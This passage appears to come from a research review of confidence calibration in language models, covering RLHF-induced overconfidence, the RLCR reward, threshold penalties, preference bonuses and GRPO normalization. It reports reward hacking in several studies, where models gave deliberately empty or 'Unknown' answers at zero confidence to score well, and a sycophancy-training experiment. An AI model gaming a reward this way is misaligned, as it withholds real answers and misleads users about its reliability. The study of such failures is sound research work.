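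More recent models can still state badly calibrated confidence. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano label short texts and state their confidence. Their ECE was 0.33 and 0.27 respectively on a humor data set, and 0.62 and 0.45 on one about emotional tone. People disagree about such labels, so these are harder tests than trivia. We can't tell from these figures which stage of training is responsible, because there is no earlier version of the same model to compare.

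### Wording

Zhou and colleagues looked at how often models hedge or use emphatic phrases at each stage of training. They compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model, a supervised model and one trained with RLHF. They also compared base versions of Llama 2 with the chat versions, which had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Each model answered multiple-choice exam questions, and the prompts often asked it to say how certain it was.

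The base models and the supervised GPT-3 model used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the RLHF models did the opposite. In the GPT-3 family, the reversal came between the supervised model and the RLHF model, which suggests that preference training caused it. But these models were successive commercial releases, and OpenAI may have changed more than the training method between them. The evidence from Llama 2 is weaker because that comparison can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

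The prompts explain most of the apparent conflict between this result and the finding that raters and reward models prefer plain answers to emphatic ones. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine deployed chat models questions without requesting an expression of certainty, only about 5% of the answers contained a hedge or emphatic phrase. The rest were plain statements, which reward models score highest. When a prompt requires an expression of certainty, the model can't give a plain statement and has to choose between emphasis and doubt. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested scores emphasis well above doubt.

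Counting phrases doesn't measure calibration, since a model that is usually right should sound certain more often than not. Zhou and colleagues also checked the accuracy of the nine deployed models. Answers with emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, where guessing would give 25%. The wording carried some information, but the emphatic answers were badly overconfident, since almost half of them were wrong. Zhou and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the base models, so we can't tell whether RLHF made the wording less reliable or only more assertive. The smallest Llama 2 chat model and a light version of Claude were exceptions, using more hedges than emphatic phrases.

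### Overconfidence from rewards in general

Almost any reward sharpens token probabilities, including one given only for correct answers, so raters' dislike of doubt does not fully explain the sharpening.

In a group of questions that a model can't tell apart, option X might be right 60% of the time and option Y 40%. A calibrated model gives X a probability of 0.6. If it also picks its answers with those probabilities, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Always picking X would be right 60% of the time, so a correctness reward pushes the model toward X. With a correctness reward of A = 1 and a drift penalty of τ = 0.1, the exact solution described by Liu and colleagues multiplies the odds of X by e^((0.6 − 0.4)/0.1), or about 7.4. This raises the probability of X from 60% to 92%, although X is still right only 60% of the time.

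After reinforcement learning, a model's token probabilities reflect how often it will choose an answer, which is no longer the same as how likely the answer is to be right. This effect doesn't depend on human raters or a preference for assertive wording. It may partly explain why Tian and colleagues got better results by asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

Xie and colleagues found extreme sharpening in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model that had already been through reinforcement learning. They sorted its answers to yes-or-no questions about short passages into ten equal groups by confidence. In nine of the ten, average confidence rounded to 1.000, while accuracy ranged from 65% to almost 100%. Yet the AUROC was 0.82, so the tiny remaining differences in probability still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

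Xie and colleagues then trained this model further in three ways on the same data from seven tasks. The average ECE, initially 0.163, fell to 0.034 with supervised fine-tuning, to 0.117 with DPO, and to 0.135 with GRPO when the reward was for correctness alone. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to a prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Xie and colleagues nevertheless say that DPO and GRPO made the model's confidence less reliable. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which accounts for most of the drop with GRPO. With DPO, accuracy rose by 3.1 percentage points while ECE fell by 4.6, so higher accuracy can't explain the whole drop. The AUROC supports their claim about reliability only for DPO, where it fell from 0.806 to 0.785, since it barely changed with GRPO.

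This experiment can't show how human preferences affect calibration, because the DPO pairs for most tasks set a right answer against a wrong one, and for mathematics and trivia the rejected answer was an empty string. The starting model had also already been sharpened, so it had little calibration left to lose. The experiment's best evidence is for the other half of the argument, that returning to a proper scoring rule can restore calibrated probabilities.

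Damani and colleagues found that models trained on correctness alone also become overconfident in the numbers they state. A rise in c after RLHF therefore doesn't prove that raters' preferences caused it.

### Changing the reward directly

An experimenter can get around this by choosing what the reward favors. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward meant to produce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. In each training prompt, a user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question and asked the model to agree. The model got 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting the user and got 0.2 for anything else. It could also earn up to 0.5 points for using words like "definitely" and "certainly".

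On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, ECE rose by a tiny 0.006, from 0.097 to 0.103. The p-value was 0.38, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in 38% of such tests. A version of the model with neutral supervised fine-tuning had an ECE of 0.099, which is also statistically indistinguishable. These results are not good evidence of any change, although Sahoo describes the increase as "directional" and the paper's title refers to a collapse.

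It would also be wrong to conclude that such rewards are harmless. The training seems to have been weak. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the user in two of the three prompts Sahoo sampled, so it may seldom have produced an agreeable answer for the reward to reinforce. Sahoo estimates that reliably detecting an effect of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The measure was also a poor match for the reward. The reward favored agreement and confident wording, while the test measured the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D on questions where no user suggested anything. A model could easily learn to say "definitely" without changing those probabilities.

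A better test of the preference reward needs two training runs that use the same starting model, prompts and algorithm and differ only in what the reward favors. Leng and colleagues come close to this in a set of runs they included to check their own method. In the PPO run described above, the training prompts never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model never rated one. In a second run, they kept the same reward model but asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts.

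The effect on Llama 3 was large. When the model answered at once, its average confidence, calculated as before, was between 0.988 and 1.000 on all six data sets. On the questions about popular misconceptions, it was 0.988, up from 0.873 before any PPO and 0.890 after the ordinary run, with 44% of the answers right. The AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, which means the model was giving nearly every answer the highest confidence score.

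A third run used the same prompts with a reward model that Leng and colleagues had retrained to favor low scores on poor answers. ECE was lower than in the second run on all six data sets, and average confidence ended slightly below its level before PPO. Because the prompts were the same, the difference must come from the reward model. This is evidence against the request for a score having caused the earlier result by itself, for instance by making the model repeat a habit.

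These runs are the clearest evidence that a biased preference reward raises stated confidence. They also suggest that the ordinary run had so little effect because the reward model can only favor high confidence scores when the responses it rates include them. The same changes were much smaller for Mistral-7B, perhaps because Leng and colleagues trained it with a learning rate five times lower and a drift penalty that started five times higher.

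Even this design isolates only a bias in the reward model, and that bias probably didn't come from raters comparing confidence scores. Measuring how much the raters contribute would require training two reward models on the same human comparisons, one of them after balancing the tone of the preferred and rejected answers, and then using each to train the same language model. None of the studies described here did that.

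## Adding a calibration reward to a correctness reward

The simplest setting for a calibration reward is a set of questions whose answers a program can check, with no human raters. Even there, a calibration reward isn't enough on its own. When a model's stated confidence c equals its probability p of being correct, its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0. A model can therefore get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as a blank one, and stating a confidence of 0.

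This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Damani and colleagues produced it when they took a model that answered 63.0% of their test questions correctly and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier score and ECE were perfect.

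Applying the reward only to the part of the output where the model discusses and states its confidence prevented the collapse. Accuracy was then 62.0% and ECE was 0.08. But AUROC was only 0.53, so the confidence scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

### RLCR

Damani and colleagues add the Brier score to a correctness reward and call the result RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With A and λ both equal to 1, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². At a confidence of 0.6, those rewards are 0.84 and −0.36. A deliberate error with a confidence of 0 still earns 0, but an honest attempt now earns more on average.

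Their theorem has two parts. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest at c = p. Among answers with honestly stated confidence, it is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The first part holds because the Brier score is strictly proper and A doesn't depend on c. For the second, the expected reward at c = p is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which rises with p, so a better answer always pays more.

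The proof also covers other proper scoring rules, as long as, at every confidence c, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by at most A. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which is never more than 1. For the log score, the penalty is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The difference, ln((1 − c)/c), grows without limit as c approaches 0, so no finite correctness reward makes the log score safe at every confidence level.

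Damani and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. With the Brier score as the calibration reward, the model was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log score, it named an invalid option and gave a confidence of 0 on nearly every question.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the 20,000 training questions, so low confidence was often justified. The test questions included both paragraphs. The table also gives averages over six data sets that the model was not trained on.

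| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

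The 0.9-point difference in HotpotQA accuracy between RLCR and correctness-only training is well within the margin of error of about 3 points for each figure. The correctness-only model's ECE of 0.37 is its share of wrong answers, because its stated confidence was near 100% almost every time.

The classifier in the third row is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. Using it gives most of the improvement in ECE on HotpotQA, so calibrated confidence there doesn't require RLCR. But RLCR needs only one model, and its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones better on unfamiliar questions.

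Most of RLCR's calibration gain comes from its reward, although RLCR also asks the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. The same request lowered the correctness-only model's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while an RLCR model that skipped the analysis had an ECE of 0.09. The analysis improves calibration some more but makes responses longer (249 tokens on average, against 113 without it).

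The average for unfamiliar data combines widely varying results. Compared with correctness-only training, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.06 on trivia, from 0.60 to 0.16 on graduate-level science, and from 0.61 to 0.19 on competition mathematics. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.88 to 0.34, which is still poor. On school mathematics, ECE was 0.20 with both methods.

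On CommonsenseQA, adding the calibration reward raised ECE from 0.09 to 0.30. Both models were right about 91% of the time, so the correctness-only model's usual near-certainty was close to its accuracy. The RLCR model's error came mostly from underconfidence, since only 9% of its answers were wrong and overconfidence could therefore account for at most 0.09 of its ECE. Its AUROC was still higher, at 0.73 compared with 0.50 for the correctness-only model.

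Some overconfidence also remained. When Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidences in the different answers often added up to more than 1, although only one answer could be right.

The size of the benefit depends on the starting model. With OLMo-2-7B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 after correctness-only training and 0.09 after RLCR. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.36 and 0.23. For both models, accuracy differed by less than a point between the two training methods.

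### How large the calibration reward can be

RLCR gives the correctness reward and the Brier score equal weight. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which other combinations are safe. They describe a reward by two functions: f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. The expected reward is then

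E = p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c).

For E to peak at c = p, its derivative must be zero there, so p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0. Rearranging this, and requiring it at every confidence level, gives the first condition:

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0

Because c − 1 is negative and c is positive, the inequality means f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases. It also ensures that c = p is a maximum.

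The second condition is that f is at least as large as g as c approaches 0. When a model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward changes with p at a rate of f − g, which is the model's gain from being right more often. If this difference is not negative near zero, it can't become negative as c increases, because f never falls and g never rises.

Tan and colleagues call a reward "non-hackable" if it makes honest confidence and best effort optimal, and they prove that the two conditions are necessary and sufficient. When the ratio is strictly below zero, no other strategy earns as much reward. A correctness reward alone meets the definition only in the weaker sense, because it gives every stated confidence the same reward. Any f and g can be rewritten as a fixed correctness reward minus a scoring rule, although Tan and colleagues present their result as more general than the RLCR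 theorem. The main advantage of their result is that it is easier to apply.

For a Brier score with weight λ and a correctness reward of A, the functions are f(c) = A − λ(1 − c)² and g(c) = −λc². Both ratios equal −2λ, so the first condition holds for any positive λ. But at c = 0, f − g equals A − λ, so λ must not exceed A.

An honest model's expected reward is Ap − λp(1 − p). With A = 1 and λ = 2, this becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5, while a deliberate error with a confidence of 0 earns 0. More generally, the deliberate error pays better whenever p is below 1 − A/λ. Here is the expected reward for an honest attempt with A = 1:

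| p | Correctness reward alone | Brier score added, λ = 1 | Brier score added, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Even the safe weight, λ = 1, reduces the reward for improving on hard questions. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 0.20 to the expected reward with correctness alone, but only 0.08 with RLCR.

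### Where models learned to give up

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small instruction-following model, with each type of reward. They used two mathematics collections, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and two versions of HotpotQA. The modified version of HotpotQA keeps both needed paragraphs for easy questions, removes one for medium questions and removes both for hard questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with A = 1 throughout. The log score has a weight of 1, so a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward whenever p is below about 0.65.

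| Data set and difficulty | Correctness only | Brier, λ = 1 | Brier, λ = 2 | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 93.9 |
| BigMath, medium | 75.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 27.5 |
| DeepMath-103K, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath-103K, medium | 39.4 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath-103K, hard | 41.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
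| HotpotQA modified, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 20.2 |
| HotpotQA modified, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 | 6.2 |
| HotpotQA modified, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| HotpotQA original | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 |

The modified HotpotQA results fit the theory best. With λ = 2, the model lost 16% of its correct answers on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, so it gave up most often where doing so earned the most reward. Under unsafe rewards, Tan and colleagues found some responses that were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This failure could be hard to notice because overall accuracy might still rise during training while the model stops answering the hardest questions.

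On DeepMath-103K, the model gave up on more questions than the reward encouraged. Its accuracy on easy questions was 53% with correctness-only training, so p must have been above 0.5 on some of them, and giving up on those lowered the reward with λ = 2. On BigMath, accuracy hardly changed with λ = 2, even though only 32% of answers to hard questions were right and giving up on many of those questions would have raised the reward.

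Tan and colleagues leave open when the exploit appears, but their figures suggest that it depends on how often the model is right. With correctness-only training, the model was right about two thirds of the time on BigMath and the original HotpotQA, where λ = 2 did no damage, and less than half the time on the other two data sets. A model may first learn to give up on all questions, which increases its reward only if most of its attempts fail, and learn later, if at all, which questions to give up on. Four data sets are too few to confirm this.

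Damani and colleagues also tried the log score on modified HotpotQA questions, with the larger Qwen2.5-7B, and saw no sign of reward hacking. Accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% with the Brier score. But they measured accuracy on questions that included both needed paragraphs, so they could have missed a model that gave up only when paragraphs were missing. They suspect that the exploit depends on the data and model size.

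Even the log score is safe in practice if its weight is small enough. Tan and colleagues had the model state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 and converted it so that the lowest possible value of c was about 0.005. With this minimum and a log-score weight of about 0.19, deliberately answering wrong could never increase the reward, and accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training on all four data sets.

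### Penalties that depend on a threshold

A developer may sometimes want a model to withhold answers that are probably wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose a scoring rule that encourages this directly. Grading by accuracy alone encourages guessing, because a guess has some chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none. Their rule sets a threshold t and gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", while a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is right three times out of four averages 0 by answering, the same as it would get for "I don't know". In general, answering has the higher expected score exactly when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above t.

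Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this rule into a training method in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They first chose a random threshold for each mathematics problem and stated it in the prompt, together with the penalty. This failed because the trained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, refused to answer about equally often at every threshold. It refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

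They then had the model answer every question and state its confidence c. To calculate the reward, they treated the model as having answered at every threshold up to c and said "I don't know" at every higher one, then averaged the points over all thresholds. They rescaled the points so that a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1 at every threshold. With equal weight on all thresholds, a right answer then earns 2c − c² and a wrong one earns −c². Since 2c − c² equals 1 − (1 − c)², this is exactly the RLCR reward, so RLCR trains a model for every threshold at once.

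Training a model for a single confidence threshold teaches it less than RLCR does. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 0.5. When they later asked this model to state its confidence on HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.31, ten times RLCR's.

Wu and colleagues evaluated their method on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, using a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on bins. Calibration error was 0.177, compared with 0.560 after correctness-only training, and AUROC was 0.902, up from 0.786. Accuracy was also slightly higher, at 39.5% compared with 36.1%. On the easier AIME 2024 competition, calibration error fell from 0.223 to 0.032.

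They describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects independently of knowledge. Their results on SimpleQA only partly support this. Without any training on factual questions, the model's AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, meaning its confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459, close to the 0.451 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the small model was right only 6% of the time, so an error of 0.459 means its average stated confidence must still have been roughly 40% or more.

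Standard PPO training already includes a network, the critic, that could supply a confidence estimate. The critic learns to predict the reward, so when the reward is for correctness alone, its prediction is an estimate of p. Wu and colleagues found that the critic was better calibrated than the stated numbers on BeyondAIME, with an error of 0.061, but much worse on SimpleQA, with an error of 0.665.

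They also trained models to state a confidence for each step of a solution, but the reward still depended only on the final answer. One version multiplied the step confidences to get an overall confidence, and another took the lowest. Multiplication lets a model be overconfident about every step of a wrong solution and still report a reasonable overall confidence, since ten steps at 0.8 give 0.11. When the lowest is used, the model has to give at least one step a low confidence to get a low overall confidence. With GPT-5 judging the individual steps, AUROC was 0.617 before training, 0.741 with multiplication and 0.788 with the lowest confidence.

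### Rules that err toward over- or underconfidence

Averaging over thresholds gives a different reward if the points are left as Kalai and colleagues set them. With equal weights, a correct answer given with confidence c earns f(c) = c and a wrong one earns g(c) = c + ln(1 − c). Tan and colleagues call this reward the Brier-log hybrid. A mistake loses 99 points at t = 0.99, so strict thresholds strongly affect the average and overconfidence is penalized heavily. The rescaling that leads to RLCR is equivalent to giving each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t), which reduces the effect of strict thresholds.

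Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable reward is a weighted average of these threshold penalties, plus constants that give a right answer at least as much reward as a wrong one. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing which thresholds to weight most heavily.

All these rewards are highest on average at c = p, but they differ in what a model loses by missing it. Tan and colleagues define two families of rules, called Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, which lean further in the named direction as k increases. For a model with p = 0.6, the expected losses are:

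| Rule | States 0.4 (too low) | States 0.8 (too high) |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Brier, λ = 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.038 | 0.077 |

The Brier score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. As k grows, Underconfidence-k approaches the hybrid, and Overconfidence-k approaches the correctness reward alone, which penalizes neither error. A model that could always state p exactly would have no reason to behave differently under any of the rules in the table. Real models can only estimate p, so it matters which error a rule penalizes more.

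In experiments on three small models, average confidence relative to accuracy mostly fell as the rules moved from the overconfident end to the underconfident end. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K, where many responses broke the required format. On BigMath, Qwen 2.5 3B was most overconfident after correctness-only training and slightly less so after training with Overconfidence-1000. It was well calibrated after training with either the Brier score or the hybrid.

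Tan and colleagues report that accuracy was largely similar across these rules, except that the hybrid did much worse on DeepMath-103K. Its accuracy there was 33.1% on easy questions, 22.6% on medium ones and 29.2% on hard ones, compared with 53.1%, 39.4% and 41.9% for correctness-only training. The hybrid is non-hackable, so deliberate errors can't be the best strategy under it. Accuracy may have dropped because honest attempts earn so little reward. At p = 0.4, the expected reward is 0.09 with the hybrid, 0.16 with RLCR and 0.40 with correctness alone, and a gain as small as the hybrid's may be hard to distinguish from noise during training. A developer who chose the hybrid to offset a bonus for assertive answers could lose accuracy on hard questions in the same way.

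## Weighting a calibration reward against a bonus for assertiveness

A model trained with RLCR earns the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, p. Adding a preference reward changes which stated confidence is best, and the size of the change is easy to calculate if the preference reward has a simple form. The two cases below are illustrations, not published results. Both assume that the model knows p, that training finds the response with the highest expected reward, and that sounding sure earns the same bonus whether the answer is right or wrong.

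### A bonus that rises with stated confidence

Suppose the preference reward adds b × c to the score of an answer. Here b is the gap between claiming certainty and claiming no confidence at all, after the developer has multiplied the preference reward by its weight. The expected reward is

Ap − λ[p(1 − p) + (c − p)²] + bc

and its derivative with respect to c is b − 2λ(c − p). Setting this to zero gives the best stated confidence, up to a maximum of 1:

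c = p + b/(2λ)

With a bonus weight of b = 0.2 and a calibration weight of λ = 1, a model that is right 60% of the time maximizes its expected reward by stating 70% confidence. The exaggeration worsens its expected Brier score by 0.01 but adds 0.02 to its bonus. Stated confidence rises by 0.1 for every answer whose probability of being correct, p, is below 0.9, so these answers keep their order. Answers with p above 0.9 all get a stated confidence of 1, so a reader can't tell which of them are more likely to be correct.

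A larger λ reduces the shift, and λ = 2 would halve it to 0.05. But too large a λ makes deliberate errors profitable, as it did without a preference reward. A sure error (p = 0) does best with c = b/(2λ) and then earns b²/(4λ). A real attempt earns that amount plus

p[A + b − λ(1 − p)]

which is positive for every p above zero only if λ ≤ A + b. The bonus loosens the old limit of A a little, because an answer with a higher p also collects more of the bonus. The table shows what happens with A = 1 and b = 0.2.

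| λ | Best stated confidence at p = 0.6 | Deliberate errors pay when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.90 | never |
| 1 | 0.70 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.68 | never |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

No value of λ both limits the shift to 0.05 and prevents deliberate errors from increasing the total reward. The first condition needs λ ≥ 10b and the second needs λ ≤ A + b, so both can hold only if b is at most A/9, or about 0.11 here. The developer has to give the preference reward a smaller weight, raise A to at least 1.8, or find raters or a reward model with less bias. Raising A and λ together has almost the same effect as lowering the preference weight, since only the ratios between A, λ and b affect the best response. Both changes also reduce the influence of everything else that raters value in an answer, because the preference reward reflects those qualities too.

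Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran into a related problem in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, where they trained search agents (models that look things up before answering) without a preference reward. At λ = 1, an answer given with a confidence of 0 earns nothing, whether it is right or wrong. They tried λ = 1/3 so that a right answer would earn more than a wrong one. The table shows that this is the worst choice if the reward also includes a bonus for assertiveness.

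Their other reward gives a right answer 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²) and a wrong answer −β₂c². If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, this is the usual sum with λ = β and A = 1 + β, so λ cannot exceed A. Setting β = 2 would safely hold the shift to 0.05. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the reward is not proper.

### A flat bonus for leaving out the hedge

Preference data mostly show a penalty on hedged wording, so a flat bonus may be closer to what raters do. Suppose a model can either state c = p beside its answer or make a plain statement, which counts as c = 1 and earns an extra B. The plain statement has an expected Brier penalty of λ(1 − p) and the honest one λp(1 − p). The difference is λ(1 − p)², so the plain statement pays better when B is larger than that, meaning when

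p > 1 − √(B/λ)

With B = 0.09 and λ = 1, the model outputs 100% confidence whenever p is above 0.7 and is perfectly calibrated below that. An answer with a 71% chance of being right therefore gets the same confidence as one with a 99% chance.

The bonus of 0.09 is the lower of the two estimates of b from the human preference data earlier. The higher estimate, 0.18, would lower the threshold to 0.58. Once B reaches λ, the model drops every hedge. If the developer adds the OpenAssistant reward model's scores at full weight, the gap of 5.89 between its scores for plain and hedged replies puts B far above λ.

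Raising λ is an inefficient remedy because of the square root. Moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 would require λ = 9, and with A = 1, deliberate errors would then increase the expected reward whenever p was below 0.89.

### Why every bonus of this kind distorts confidence

Any bonus that varies with stated confidence causes this distortion, whatever its shape. Let h(c) be any extra reward that depends on stated confidence but not on the outcome. Honesty remains the best policy only if a model that reports something other than its true probability never gains more from h than it loses on the Brier score. So the values of h at two confidence levels can differ by at most λ times the squared distance between them. If we go from 0 to 1 in n equal steps, each step changes h by at most λ/n², so the total change is at most λ/n. Since n can be arbitrarily large, h must be the same at 0 and 1. The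 same argument works for any other two points, so only a constant bonus leaves the reward proper. For smooth rewards, the theorem of Tan and colleagues leads to the same conclusion.

Bonuses that discourage overconfidence also shift the best stated confidence away from the true probability of success, p. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) adds the term 4c(1 − c), which is largest at c = 0.5, to a Brier reward to keep an agent's stated confidence c from collapsing to 0 or 1. If the term has weight w and the Brier score has weight 1, expected reward is highest when c = (p + 2w)/(1 + 4w). With w = 0.1, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time does best to state 79% confidence. The paper reports that ranking quality gets somewhat worse. This doesn't follow from the formula, which keeps predictions in the same order but moves them closer together.

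Theorists studied this problem in people before anyone trained language models this way. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold. The forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall that the mayor would otherwise rent, so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. If the mayor knows what the forecaster stands to gain, a payment that cancels the gain and adds an ordinary scoring rule restores honesty. Boutilier shows that if the mayor knows the gain only roughly, the size of the uncertainty and how sharply the scoring rule punishes errors limit how far the forecaster might misreport.

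The same remedy would work for the rising bonus if developers subtracted an estimate of b × c from the reward. If they estimated b at 0.15 when it was really 0.2, a shift of 0.025 would remain at λ = 1. Developers can estimate the bonus more easily than the mayor can, because they supply it themselves and can measure it.

### What the formulas leave out

The weakest assumption is that the bonus ignores correctness, since raters notice some bad answers. If sounding sure adds b × c to the reward for right answers and nothing for wrong ones, the average bonus is p × b × c, and the shift at p = 0.6 falls from 0.1 to 0.06. Raters will also mark down a blank or absurd answer regardless of its confidence. That works like a larger A and allows a larger λ, though it protects less against plausible errors.

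The real bonus could level off above 0.8, or fall near 1 if raters dislike claims of total certainty, rather than follow a straight line or a single jump. A real model also has to estimate p, and its errors will add to the shift or partly cancel it.

Training also may not reach the optimum. In the exact solution with a drift penalty, when 0.7 is the best choice, the odds of saying 0.7 rather than 0.9 rise by a factor of e^(0.04λ/τ). With λ = 1 and τ = 0.1, that factor is only about 1.5, so a model that started out saying 90% nearly every time would keep saying it. With τ = 0.001, the penalty would not prevent the shift to 0.7. A model can therefore stay overconfident under a proper reward because of the drift penalty, and a developer who blamed raters for this would be wrong about the cause.

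### Estimating the bonus

Researchers can estimate b by asking raters to compare answers that differ only in stated confidence. Suppose raters choose "90% sure" over "50% sure" 52% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap is 0.08. Dividing that by the 0.4 difference in confidence gives b = 0.2, the value in the examples above. So a bias too small to notice in casual inspection can shift stated confidence by 0.1.

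Such a small bias also takes many comparisons to measure. About 2,400 comparisons give a margin of error of 2 percentage points, barely enough to distinguish 52% from 50%. Estimating b to within 0.05 would take about 38,000. Comparing 10% with 90% would reduce that to about 9,600, but only if the bonus is linear.

A reward model is much cheaper to test, since it can score both versions of thousands of answers. Fein and colleagues' matched pairs are a good template for the wording, but the pairs used to estimate c should cover several confidence levels. The developer needs the average gap in score, because a win rate doesn't show how large the gap is. This average should be calculated separately for right and wrong answers, to check whether the bonus is independent of correctness.

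Reward models don't all use the same scale, so a score gap of 0.2 may not mean what it would mean among raters. *WildReward* (2026) uses half of a set of comparisons to fit a multiplier and a constant that turn score gaps into probabilities, then checks the result on the other half. A developer could use the multiplier to see whether a reward model exaggerates the raters' bias. To choose λ, though, the developer needs the raw gap times the preference weight, because that is what the language model receives in training.

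### What group normalization does to the weights

The formulas assume that training maximizes the reward as written, but GRPO, the algorithm used in many calibration experiments, usually doesn't. It scores a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this as the typical way to train with a calibration reward.

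Dividing scores by their group's standard deviation can undo a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the forecasts in a group are 0.7 and half are 0.9. The 0.9 forecasts score 0.08 better if the event happens and 0.32 worse if it doesn't, so on average they score 0.04 worse, as they should. But the standard deviation of the group's scores is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. After the division, the 0.9 forecasts score either 2 better or 2 worse, and because they score better 70% of the time, training favors them.

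Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this effect in two experiments in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They first used the log score to reward a minimal model on an artificial task with 20 kinds of questions, each with its own fixed chance of a "yes". With standard GRPO, the model gave the lowest available probability when the true chance was below one half and the highest when it was above. ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they subtracted the average reward but did not divide by the standard deviation. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell, and ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was about the same either way, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

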